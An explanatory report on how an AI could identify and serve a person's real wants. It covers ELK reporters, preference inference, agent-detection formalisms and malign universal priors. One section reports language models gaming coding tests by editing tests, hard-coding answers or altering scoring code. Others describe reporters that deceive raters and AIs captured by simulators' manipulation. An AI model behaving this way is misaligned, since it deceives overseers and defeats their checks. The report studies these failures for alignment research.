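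He also considers preventing the AI from using its model of the person at the button. But the AI might then build a description of the strawberry so elaborate that it contains a model of the person's reactions. He still thinks this problem may be solvable, for example by limiting how complicated the strawberry concept can become.

### Translating knowledge or simulating a rater

The same difficulty arises in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) diamond example. People add a part called the reporter to the predictive model to answer questions about the diamond, and they train the reporter on cases they can judge confidently from video.

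ARC contrasts two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator expresses the predictive model's information about the diamond in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

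Every predictable mistake in the training labels favours the human simulator, which reproduces it. Perfect labels would remove this advantage of 81 bits per 1,000 labels, but they wouldn't favour the direct translator, because both reporters would answer every training question correctly.

ARC therefore considers penalties that might break the tie, and looks for a counterexample to each:

- A penalty on complexity might help because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the more complicated the predictive model becomes, the more complicated translation may become, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.
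- A penalty on computing time could favour translation, since the predictive model has already done most of the work. It may not help if working out what a person would conclude is easy in the training cases. ARC regards this idea as more promising than the others it had considered up to that point.
- A penalty for reading the late stages of a prediction might discourage the reporter from looking at the predicted video. But what people will believe may become clear before what is true. If a thief first tampers with the camera, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice, a reporter could already answer that it is safe.

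Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could get around this by picking at random among the situations that fit what a person sees, using the predictive model's internal state as the source of randomness.

For extrapolated volition, the two reporters are likely to disagree on the questions that matter. Raters can label what the woman seems to want today, but not what she would want after learning and reflecting. Suppose the AI's model predicts that she would come to care little about smoking and a great deal about repairing things with her sister. A direct translator would report this, while a human simulator would report what a rater expects of a thoughtful smoker, probably that she would quit. Most people would find the second answer more plausible, so showing both to raters wouldn't necessarily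 reveal which reporter the clinic had.

### What trained models pursue

Programming is a convenient place to test whether trained models pursue a task or the signal that grades it. A task comes with a written description and automatic tests, and a program can pass the tests without meeting the description. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have repeatedly observed capable language models writing such programs or tampering with the grading. Some models altered the tests, some wrote the expected answers directly into their programs, and some changed the scoring code. In some experiments, researchers made the tests contradict the description, so any program that met the description would fail, and some models still passed. Explicit instructions often reduced the behaviour but didn't always stop it.

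When asked, models sometimes acknowledged that the user wouldn't have wanted this. In those cases they seem to have understood the task well enough but acted on something else, so a better concept of the user's wishes wouldn't fix the problem.

These observations don't show that the models' goal is a high score. A model may have learned habits that earned reward in training, and the same models also solve many problems as described. But some researchers deliberately trained models in settings where exploiting the grader earned reward, and found that the models then misbehaved in other situations. Telling a model during training that such exploits were acceptable in that setting reduced its misbehavior elsewhere. This suggests that the models learned something more general than a trick for one grader, and that what they learned depended partly on how the training presented the exploit.

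In these experiments, a programmer can read the code and tell whether it does what the user asked. The clinic can't inspect the woman's wish that way, so the evidence might look much the same whether its AI learned to satisfy the raters or to serve her.

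## Telling which physical systems have wants, and which wants

Suppose an AI has a correct physical model of the smoker's flat. The model covers every atom, including those in the woman, her cigarettes and the thermostat, but nothing in it is labelled "person". To serve her, the AI needs a rule for finding which collections of atoms have wants, and a way to work out what those wants are.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains them with his examples. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's construction. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict that it will act on its beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because we would still have to explain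 why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give us directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns the heating on when the room is too cold" and "it keeps the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

How useful the intentional stance is depends on the predictor's knowledge and computing power. An AI with a complete model of the woman's atoms and unlimited computing power could predict her evening cigarette without attributing any wants to her. It would need some other reason to look for wants, such as an instruction to interpret people by their own standards.

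David Lewis set a harder task in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants and what his words mean. Lewis relied on general principles about persons. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be roughly those someone with his life history ought to have.

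Dennett takes for granted that there is an entity to interpret and that it is rational. Lewis takes for granted a person to interpret, Karl, and the principles for interpreting him. The AI in the flat has neither an entity to interpret nor principles for interpreting it unless its designers supply them.

### Four readings of the same evenings

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how much depends on such principles in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an AI that already knows a human's policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so observing her further can't teach it anything. The AI must divide the policy into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π.

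Any reward function at all can be part of a fitting pair, because the planner could ignore it and produce π regardless. The smoker's behaviour therefore fits at least four readings:

| Reading | Her wants | How she turns them into actions |
|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker | To do exactly what she does | She always does what she wants most |
| Weak-willed quitter | To stop smoking | She plans well at breakfast and badly after work |
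| Perverse planner | To avoid everything she does | She always does what she wants least |
| Bundle of reflexes | None | She would act the same way whatever she wanted |

All four predict the same behaviour, including what she says about quitting and whether she accepts nicotine patches. Offering her patches can distinguish a polite smoker from a sincere quitter, but only if we already know roughly how each would act on her wants.

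Different readings of a person's behaviour call for very different help from an AI, and no cautious compromise is safe under all of them. Define the AI's regret as how far its result falls short of the best achievable one. Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Preferring the simplest reading does little to rule out the three odd ones, because they are almost as simple as any reading can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy takes a million bits. A program for a planner and reward function that fit her policy can't be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. But a few extra lines of code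 turn the policy's program into a program for any of the odd readings. For the contented smoker, for example, those lines give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

The intended reading probably needs more information, because it has to separate her wants from her mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to give the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may judge differently at different times. This suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture.

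Simplicity would not be enough even if the conjecture were wrong, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives another reading of almost the same length. In the reversed reading, the weak-willed quitter wants to go on smoking. She sabotages herself by throwing her cigarettes away at breakfast, and the sabotage fails when she smokes in the evening.

Taking a program's running time into account doesn't solve the problem. A designer could invent a programming language in which the intended reading is a single symbol, but would first have to work out what the intended reading is.

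### Assumptions that would narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonably rational behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes.

Assuming that people are roughly rational rules out the perverse planner, but an AI that assumes this will still conclude that someone who smokes a cigarette every night wants to smoke. If the AI instead allows for a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, it can estimate the bias and the smoker's wants together. It can then consider that she smokes out of weak will, but it corrects only for biases that its designers thought of.

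In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some of them from others. For example, the woman's desire to live long enough to see her nieces grow up is evidence that she wants to quit. This kind of inference could help identify wants that she never gets a chance to act on. But the AI still needs some of her values to start from, and the problem of the four readings arises again for those.

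Designers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants to win money and has judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

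If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. This check works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. For a human, we would have to find out what the corresponding brain states represent.

Accepting the weak-willed reading also carries a risk. If the woman plans badly, an AI that maximizes her reward could do better by making her decisions for her, and it might even change how she thinks. Most people would say such a plan lacks self-determination, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge their mathematics doesn't yet capture.

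### Comparing a goal with a list of reactions

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's two stances into a calculation by comparing how well two classes of explanation fit a system's behaviour. One class treats the system as a device, which follows a table of reactions to situations. The other treats it as an agent, which pursues a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the device and agent classes assign to the observed behaviour, and both classes are equally likely at the start, then the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_d + M_g).

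They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, while an agent could aim to reach any one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because simple reactions explained its route even less well.

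The result depends heavily on which goals the calculation allows. In another trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device explanation was better by about a trillion to one if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation was better by an even larger factor if an agent could occasionally change goals. An AI that expected the smoker to have one fixed goal could mistake her for a device, because she resolves at breakfast to quit and buys cigarettes after work.

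Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the method breaks down when a system has very few possible behaviours. For example, suppose the smoker is in the same situation every evening, can only smoke or not smoke, and smokes on two of three evenings. Under the formulas that Orseau and colleagues use when goals don't change, her sequence of choices has a probability of 1/12 whether she is a device, an agent with the goal of smoking, or an agent with the goal of not smoking. The probabilities are equal because the formulas allow an agent to make mistakes at any rate from 0 to 100%. Observing more evenings would leave the probability that she is an agent at exactly one half and the two opposite goals equally likely.

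Requiring agents to succeed more often than they fail would break the tie between the goals, but in the smoker's case it would favour smoking.

Choosing a measure of simplicity is also difficult. If the measure leaves out computing time, adding a fixed amount of planning code turns any agent into a device, so the distinction becomes weak. If it penalizes devices for long computations but doesn't penalize agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this by penalizing complicated goals more heavily. They also assume that somebody has already separated the system from its surroundings and identified its inputs and outputs, which the AI in the flat would have to do itself.

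### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The squares are icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability only 0.75. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. The mouse is an agent because it would start choosing left if someone usually put the cheese there instead and it had time to learn this.

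Further experiments show which things the mouse wants for their own sake. The mouse also adapts to changes in the ice, since it should aim left if it nearly always slips the wrong way. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would ignore the ice. The method therefore classifies the cheese as a goal and the mouse's position as a means. An AI could run such experiments inside its world model instead of on a real mouse.

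This shows which variable matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants more or less of it. A mouse that wanted cheese but always ran away from it would adapt to the same changes. Kenton and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that every agent maximizes its expected utility. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is needed, and it also excludes the weak-willed quitter.

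The results also depend on which variables someone includes. If the model of the smoker includes cigarettes but not nicotine, she will appear to want cigarettes for their own sake. The method groups decisions into agents by the goals they serve, so if her evening purchases respond only to nicotine and her morning promises respond only to her health, it will count her as two agents.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case in machine learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another part predicts how well they will turn out. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one. A purely physical model doesn't determine which level of detail to use.

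### Reading a decision procedure from a brain

Ku's MetaEthical.AI project, introduced in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, tries to specify the whole route from physics to ethics as a computer program. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world with the adult human brains already marked, so it doesn't have to find people.

For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm, a structure of beliefs, preferences and rules for acting on them. It needs a translation from brain states to states of that algorithm. Letting the brain run for a moment and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the program selects the algorithm that best meets several further criteria. The algorithm should describe the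 brain's workings compactly and explain as much of them as possible. Its beliefs should be coherent, and its choices should serve its preferences.

This gives Ku an advantage over methods that use behaviour alone. The contented smoker and the weak-willed quitter act identically, but a brain in which craving and resolve are separate processes would be awkward to translate into an algorithm with a single want. The demand for rationality counts against interpreting someone as a perverse planner. It also counts to some extent against interpreting them as a weak-willed quitter, so the result depends heavily on how the program weighs rationality against an accurate description of the brain.

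Ku's algorithms include higher-order preferences, which are about what to value and how to decide. The smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that want. To find her rational values, the program simulates many ways she might develop. It gives more weight to those that satisfy her higher-order standards and keep her recognizably herself. It then combines the resulting values, works out what they refer to in the world, and combines them with everyone else's.

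A reader asked how the program could separate values from distortions, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku replied that a distortion is any change in a person's values that doesn't come from applying her higher-order standards. This definition works for a smoker who regrets her craving, but it gives much less guidance for someone who has no settled view about which of her desires should govern the others.

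Ku reported that about 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, and that running the program would take an astronomical amount of computing. The project is better judged as a precise philosophical theory than as a plan for a machine.

### Looking for programs that preceded the AI

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), starts without a supplied list of brains. It relies on a theory that Kosoy and Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* to let an agent reason about a physical world that includes it. Each hypothesis in this theory covers both physical states and computations, and different hypotheses can describe the physical states in different ontologies. A mathematical construction called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs.

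The underlying idea is counterfactual. If 7 × 8 had a different result, a working calculator would display a different number, so the calculator is running that multiplication. A stone would be unaffected. Similarly, a human mind would count as a program if its outputs affect the physical world.

The AI looks for programs that were running before anyone switched it on. A program is a precursor if it could have prevented the AI from existing. The AI then classifies the precursors by how much they resemble agents, tries to identify its user among them, and acts to increase that user's utility.

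PreDCA measures agency by comparing what a program does with what random policies would do. For a utility function U, the program's score is −log₂ of the probability that a random policy achieves at least as much U as the program does. PreDCA attributes a utility function to a program if the function is simple to state and gives the program a high score.

Suppose the smoker has a cigarette on 80 of 100 evenings, and a random policy is a coin toss each evening. The probability of at least 80 heads in 100 tosses is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the goal "smoke as often as possible" scores about 31 bits. Nearly all random policies lead to no more smoking than hers, so the goal "smoke as little as possible" scores almost nothing. The perverse planner fails for the same reason. The goal "do exactly what she did each evening" scores 100 bits but takes much longer to state, and whether it ranks first depends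 on the exact definitions of randomness and simplicity.

In this simplified case, PreDCA would conclude that she wants to smoke. A real application would consider everything her mind would do in every situation, including buying patches and asking friends to hide her cigarettes. That might reveal a goal that explains both these actions and her smoking. But goals score higher when people achieve them, so PreDCA is likely to underrate wants that people repeatedly fail to act on.

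PreDCA takes its goals from programs that were running before the AI, so the AI can't make its task easier by changing people afterwards. Kosoy also intended it to deal with hypotheses in which the user is simulated. Even a first real-world demonstration would probably take many people many years.

### Five cases that test the criteria

The four methods differ in how they divide the world into agents, as five cases show: a thermostat, a corporation, an infant, a person with dementia, and two people who share a plan. The papers discuss the thermostat, the corporation and agents who share a goal. The infant and the person with dementia are new cases to which this report applies the papers' criteria.

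| Case | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MetaEthical.AI | PreDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | An agent only together with its designers | Has no brain to interpret | A very weak agent |
| Corporation | An agent if a goal explains its behaviour best | An agent | Only its members count | May count if it could have stopped the AI |
| Infant | Depends on the goals allowed | An agent where it notices changed consequences | Left out, because the brain isn't adult | May count if it could have stopped the AI |
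| Person with dementia | May look like a device | May fail to adapt | Counts | May count if they could have stopped the AI |
| Two people with one plan | Depends on where someone draws the boundary | May merge into one agent | Two people | Two programs |

The thermostat gets a low score in PreDCA. If it can register only "too cold" or "warm enough" and can only turn the heating on or off, it has four possible policies. Only one of them keeps the temperature steady, so a random policy does as well with probability 1/4. This gives the thermostat a score of 2 bits, which a sensible threshold would exclude.

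Kenton and colleagues instead exclude the thermostat because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different consequences. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so they and the thermostat together count as an agent. An infant's reflexes don't adapt to new consequences either, but evolution, which produced them, did. If we count evolution as part of the agent, the resulting goal may be the spread of genes rather than anything the infant wants.

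Dementia creates a different problem. Suppose a man looks for his late wife every afternoon. He would stop if he could remember that she had died, but he forgets each time someone tells him. He wouldn't adapt in a test that relies on repeated experience, but he might clearly adapt in one where someone reminded him just before he set out. Either way, it would be wrong to conclude that he doesn't want to see her. Whether his earlier wishes should also count is a question about how people change over time.

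PreDCA's definition counts someone as a precursor if any behaviour possible for them would have prevented the AI, which gives strange results. A programmer's infant could qualify, because it might have screamed on every night before a deadline and ended the project. A stranger on another continent who had no way of affecting the project would not. This definition may be acceptable for finding one user, but it is a poor way to decide whose wishes an extrapolation for all humanity should include.

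A search for agents can find more than people. *Discovering Agents* gives no criterion for telling a firm from a person, so an AI that served every agent it found might count a firm's goals in addition to those of its employees. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) defines agents in a way that includes bacteria and all other living organisms. To turn such a list into an extrapolation base, designers would still have to specify which agents are people.

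The case of two agents who share a plan is most troubling when one of them is an AI. Kenton and colleagues consider a human and a robot that both act to satisfy the human's preferences. Their method assigns all the decisions to a single agent because they all serve the same goal. The researchers hope a later version can separate the human from the robot, perhaps by using what each remembers. Until then, the more closely an AI's goal matches the smoker's, the harder it will be for this method to tell her decisions from the AI's.

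### What measurements of brains could supply

Some of these steps depend on measurable facts. Scientists could identify human brains by their anatomy and DNA, which would give Ku's program its list and exclude thermostats and corporations. But someone would still have to decide whether the list should include infants.

Measurements could also help with the planner. If recordings of the smoker's brain showed that her evening cigarette follows a cue without her weighing the consequences, that would support the weak-willed reading over the contented one. Experiments could show how strongly she prefers immediate rewards in other decisions. Asking her which desires she would rather not have would give evidence about her higher-order preferences.

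Other steps require more than measurement. A brain recording doesn't show how to translate brain activity into beliefs and preferences, so Ku's program needs its criteria of compactness and rationality even when it has a complete description of the brain. Measurement also wouldn't show that a person's craving is a mistake rather than one of their values, since that is a normative assumption.

Even a perfect description of a brain might not show what its wants are about. A reader of Ku's work gave the example of a thermostat whose metal spring opens and closes a switch. Nobody can tell what temperature it will maintain, if any, without checking whether the switch controls a heater or a cooler. The reader argued that human desires likewise depend on their connections to the outside world.

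Ku answered that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensations, and that people refer to outside things through descriptions such as "the cause of this sensation". On this view, the brain supplies the description and the surrounding world determines what fits it. To identify which things the smoker wants, the AI would then have to trace the causes of her sensations through her eyes, her flat and the street outside.

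## When a pointer picks out simulated humans

Simulation capture happens when a pointer meant for real humans picks out simulated humans or those who run the simulation. For example, an AI might correctly trace the smoker's messages back through the clinic's network to the woman typing them, but she could still be simulated on a computer in another world.

If designers define a human by a formula, something simulated may fit the formula better than the real person does, whatever the AI thinks about simulations. Even a goal stated in plain words can pick out the wrong people if the AI becomes convinced that it is probably simulated itself, because "the people who made me" may then refer to whoever built the simulation.

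### A person defined by her data

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes such a formula. Someone records a large amount of data about one person, such as what reaches her senses and what she does in response. The formula identifies her with the shortest computer program that reproduces these data. It then places the program in an imaginary environment with vast computing power, where it can reflect for a very long time before it outputs a number, perhaps a score for how the world turned out. The AI tries to make that number as high as possible. The person wouldn't have to write down her values.

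This approach is attractive, according to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, because designers who can't teach a machine their values might still teach it good principles for arriving at them. Christiano called his formula the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

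The formula doesn't require the shortest program to be a model of her brain. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already pointed out that if the universe follows short deterministic laws, the best specification of someone's behaviour may be little more than a description of the universe. For the smoker, that would be a program for the whole universe plus instructions for finding her keyboard in it. This program reproduces her data perfectly, but it has no separate part that anyone could move into the imaginary environment. If it runs past the end of the recording, it gives whatever she actually did next, which might be to light a cigarette.

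A civilization with far greater resources could cause worse trouble by simulating her. It could reproduce everything in the recording, work out that someone is using the recording to define a goal, and then change what the simulated woman decides. The formula would count the altered decision as hers.

### Weighing explanations by length

Formulas of this kind usually compare programs using a universal prior, a probability distribution that gives each computable explanation of the data more weight the shorter its program is. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one is shorter by 20 bits, which is less than computers normally use to store three letters, the shorter one gets 2^20 (about a million) times the weight.

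The Solomonoff prior, the best-known universal prior, ignores how long a program runs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists four programs that could predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and her surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. The local simulation isn't necessarily the shortest program, because a description of a universe's starting conditions may be much shorter than a description of one room.

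The post explains the last program by analogy with an invented programming language in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to use one long command that runs ordinary code, which needs no repetition. This shortcut would bypass any safety feature the invented language had. Similarly, the shortest program for the smoker's data may work by running a world in which someone else predicts her.

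Those predictors don't need to send anything to our world. Suppose one program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control that program's output by moving iron. If somebody in another universe consulted a universal prior, our iron would slightly affect the answer, because the prior includes that program. A prior is malign if agents with their own aims control a substantial part of its predictions.

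### The steps of the malign prior argument

The argument starts from the claim that very short programs can produce worlds with intelligent life. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and offers a guess that such a world might take about 16 bytes (128 bits), within a wider range of 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits). Half of the 128 bits specify a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such patterns, and the post gives no example of one that leads to intelligent life, so the existence of one is also a guess.

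Next, the inhabitants must want to influence other worlds enough to use computers that could serve their other purposes, since they would have to simulate the smoker to predict her. According to the post, the resources required are roughly fixed, while the number of worlds they could influence is large. Their efforts might also cancel out if a hundred civilizations wanted a hundred different things from the same prediction. But each could act with a probability of 1%, so that usually few of them act and each gains a hundredth of the available influence on average.

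The inhabitants must also control an output that is easy to specify. The simplest instruction for reading the Game of Life might be to record one cell starting at the first moment, long before anyone is alive to change it. Christiano answers that explanations without simulators have the same difficulty. A program that predicts the smoker by simulating our universe also can't start reading at the first moment, because it has to find her keyboard in a particular year. So the inhabitants only need an output that is simple to specify compared with her keyboard.

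They don't have to wait for a time that is complicated to describe, either, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. But Abram Demski has noted that life may have to evolve fairly early, since specifying a very late time could take too many bits.

Finally, the simulators must predict accurately until a prediction matters to them and then change it. This switch doesn't have to make the program longer, because it can result from the reasoning of the program's inhabitants without being written into the code. Similarly, people cheat at cards, though a program for our universe would contain no line instructing them to.

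Accurate past predictions offer limited protection against this. If the simulators' program wrongly predicts what the smoker types tomorrow, her message will expose the error and lower the program's weight, but someone may already have acted on the prediction. An error about her extrapolated volition may never be exposed, because nobody will observe what she would have decided after a thousand years of thought.

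### What it costs to find her keyboard

A program for the smoker's data has to specify a world and then where in it the data are. The second step is easy to overlook, but it also adds to the program's length. Under a universal prior, observations need not come from a living thing, so they could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Simulators who want to influence decisions would ignore stars and dust and concentrate on beings who make decisions.

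The following figures are invented to show how this could matter. They assume that the simulators run many worlds and favour simple ones, so that picking out ours takes about as much information as describing its laws.

| What the program must specify | The real woman (bits) | The simulated woman (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The simulators' world and how to read its output | 0 | 380 |
| Our universe's laws and starting conditions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
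| Where in our universe her data are | 500 | 100 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,480 |

The simulated woman gets about a million times the weight of the real one. If the simulators' world took 420 bits instead of 380, the ratio would be reversed. Nobody can estimate any of these quantities to within 40 bits, and guesses for the simulators' world alone range from 80 to 8,000 bits.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates part of the saving. Its rough guess is that simulators would care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and about one in a thousand decisions within them. Ignoring everything else would save them 30 to 40 bits, far less than the 128 bits for the Game of Life world. The post also estimates that the full facts about who is consulting the prior, and for which decision, come to about a megabyte, which makes 1,000 bytes for a world of simulators look small. But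 the megabyte doesn't measure how many fewer bits the simulators need for those facts, which is what matters, because any program that explains the data has to account for them.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains that its author used to reject the argument because the simulators' program also has to specify which planet it is simulating. The author changed their mind partly because they now accept that simulators get most of this information simply by looking only at planets with life.

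The post also suggests a limit on the saving. If the simulators' world reliably produces intelligence, a program that simulates only the real woman could use that world as a definition of intelligence, then look for something similar in our universe. It would need the same 380 bits and the same 100, plus an instruction to make the comparison. The simulators' lead can therefore be no larger than the length of that instruction, but a lead of 20 bits would still be a factor of a million.

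Running more simulations can add only a limited amount of weight. Wei Dai imagines a civilization with the same laws of physics as ours that runs a trillion simulations of our planet. If each is as easy to locate as the real planet, together they have a trillion times its weight, an advantage of about 40 bits. But no unambiguous code can give a trillion places equally long descriptions of less than about 40 bits each. So however many copies the simulators run, their total weight can't exceed that of the program for the world that contains them.

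Dai had raised a related point about the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which proposes an AI meant not to seek power. He received a $120 award for his comment that simulated aliens who predict accurately have a short description length.

The former sceptic still has many reservations. The simulators' world has to be simple and have enough computing power, our own world has to be computable, and the simulators may also have to coordinate with others like them. Their program also loses weight as time passes without interference. Only 1,023 descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, so at most 1,023 moments can be that easy to single out for an intervention. Someone who uses the prior should eventually conclude that nobody will intervene, though this could take many years. The post's author guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

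### An AI that thinks it is simulated

A universal prior, oddly, has no built-in expectation that a physical machine inside the world is doing the predicting, and the simulators' advantage depends partly on this. The prior would give a low probability to its observations coming from a robot's sensors, and the existence of simulators who care about robots would explain why they do. The post compares this with someone who concludes that God exists because it would otherwise be too unlikely to be a thinking being and not a rock. This feature of universal priors changed the former sceptic's mind. The sceptic had thought that a good prior gives simulation the probability it deserves, so if the prior predicts interference, people should expect it too, and it makes no sense to call this an attack.

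One could correct this with a naturalized inductor, a predictor that treats itself as part of the physical world. But *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that this might make simulators more influential. In its example, people give a naturalized inductor some sensor data and ask it to predict what someone will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, a modest version of extrapolated volition. Aliens guess what those data are likely to be, build many inductors of the same kind, and feed them the same data followed by a manipulative message. If most inductors that have seen these data belong to aliens, an inductor that treats itself as typical of them will predict the aliens' message.

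This is no longer a fault in the formula. The inductor has reasonable-looking grounds for thinking that it is one of the aliens' machines.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described anthropic capture, in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways that its simulators would reward. People might use this to restrain an AI they couldn't otherwise control, by giving it reason to suspect that it is in one. Rolf Nelson had earlier suggested that a friendly AI might use simulations to manipulate an unfriendly one.

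Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* considers a harmful use of the same method. It describes an AI that identifies its programmers as the causes of the keystrokes it receives, works out what they really want, and does it. A distant superintelligence runs many copies of this AI, all with the same experiences as the original. If there are a million copies and the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of them or the original, it gives itself a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the original. The most likely cause of the keystrokes is then whatever the superintelligence has chosen.

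The AI doesn't have to receive a message for this to work, since all the harm comes from its own model of what such a being would do. Yudkowsky expects the problem by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about the causes of its observations as a part of the world it is describing.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to choose as if their decisions could affect its predictions of them.
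- Its goal depends on its beliefs about its environment, so that a changed belief can misdirect it.

The superintelligence would gain a great deal if it succeeded, because copies are cheap compared with control over everything the AI might later influence.

Even for a simulated AI, "the person typing" could refer to more than one agent. If the keystrokes it receives come from a simulated woman with wishes of her own, the phrase could mean her, though whether her wishes matter morally is a separate question. If the phrase instead means whoever ultimately decides which keystrokes appear, the AI will serve the superintelligence. Any causal pointer has this difficulty, but the causal chain is longer here.

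### Whether the belief would be an error

One reply on Arbital's page treats extreme confidence in being simulated as a failure of learning. An AI that repeatedly expects a simulation and finds itself in the ordinary world should notice its mistake after the hundredth time. An AI that makes only a few such errors might be safe if people could correct each one before it did much damage, though the reply calls even that a demanding requirement.

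How quickly the AI learns whether it is simulated depends on what it expects simulators to do. Suppose it starts at odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour of being simulated, and expects that simulators would interfere at half of its decisions. Each decision without interference halves the odds, so after 17 they are slightly below even. If it instead expects simulators to wait for one pivotal decision, the lack of interference before then doesn't change the odds.

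Another contributor questions whether the belief is an error. If the AI can accurately forecast a distant superintelligence, the superintelligence can't fool it by bluffing and will have to run the million simulations. The belief will then be correct, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs won't help.

General arguments about simulation don't settle the matter. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* defends Bostrom's 2003 argument that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilizations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, nearly all that survive choose not to run them, or we are almost certainly simulated. But the argument doesn't establish which one is true, so an AI could accept it without concluding that it is simulated. To conclude that, it would need evidence about how civilizations behave, and would have to decide how to count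 the observers in its position.

### Trained networks and universal priors

No machine can compute a universal prior, so real systems can only resemble one. *Some problems with making induction benign* claims that sufficiently large convolutional networks have the same weakness, because they can run something like the Game of Life. These networks apply the same learned numbers at many positions in an image. The post suggests that a network without such sharing would probably be harmless, because training would have to set separate numbers for every step of a computation, and simulating a civilization would require an extremely large number of them.

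Language models do share their weights across positions in a text, so this reassurance doesn't apply to them. Still, a network that could represent something is far from certain to learn it. Training adjusts a network gradually and limits its computation for each prediction, which leaves no room for simulating a literal universe with people in it. There could be room for a short piece of reasoning about what simulators would probably want. A network might learn to reason this way because reasoning is useful in general, and it could then pick up the idea of simulators from human writing.

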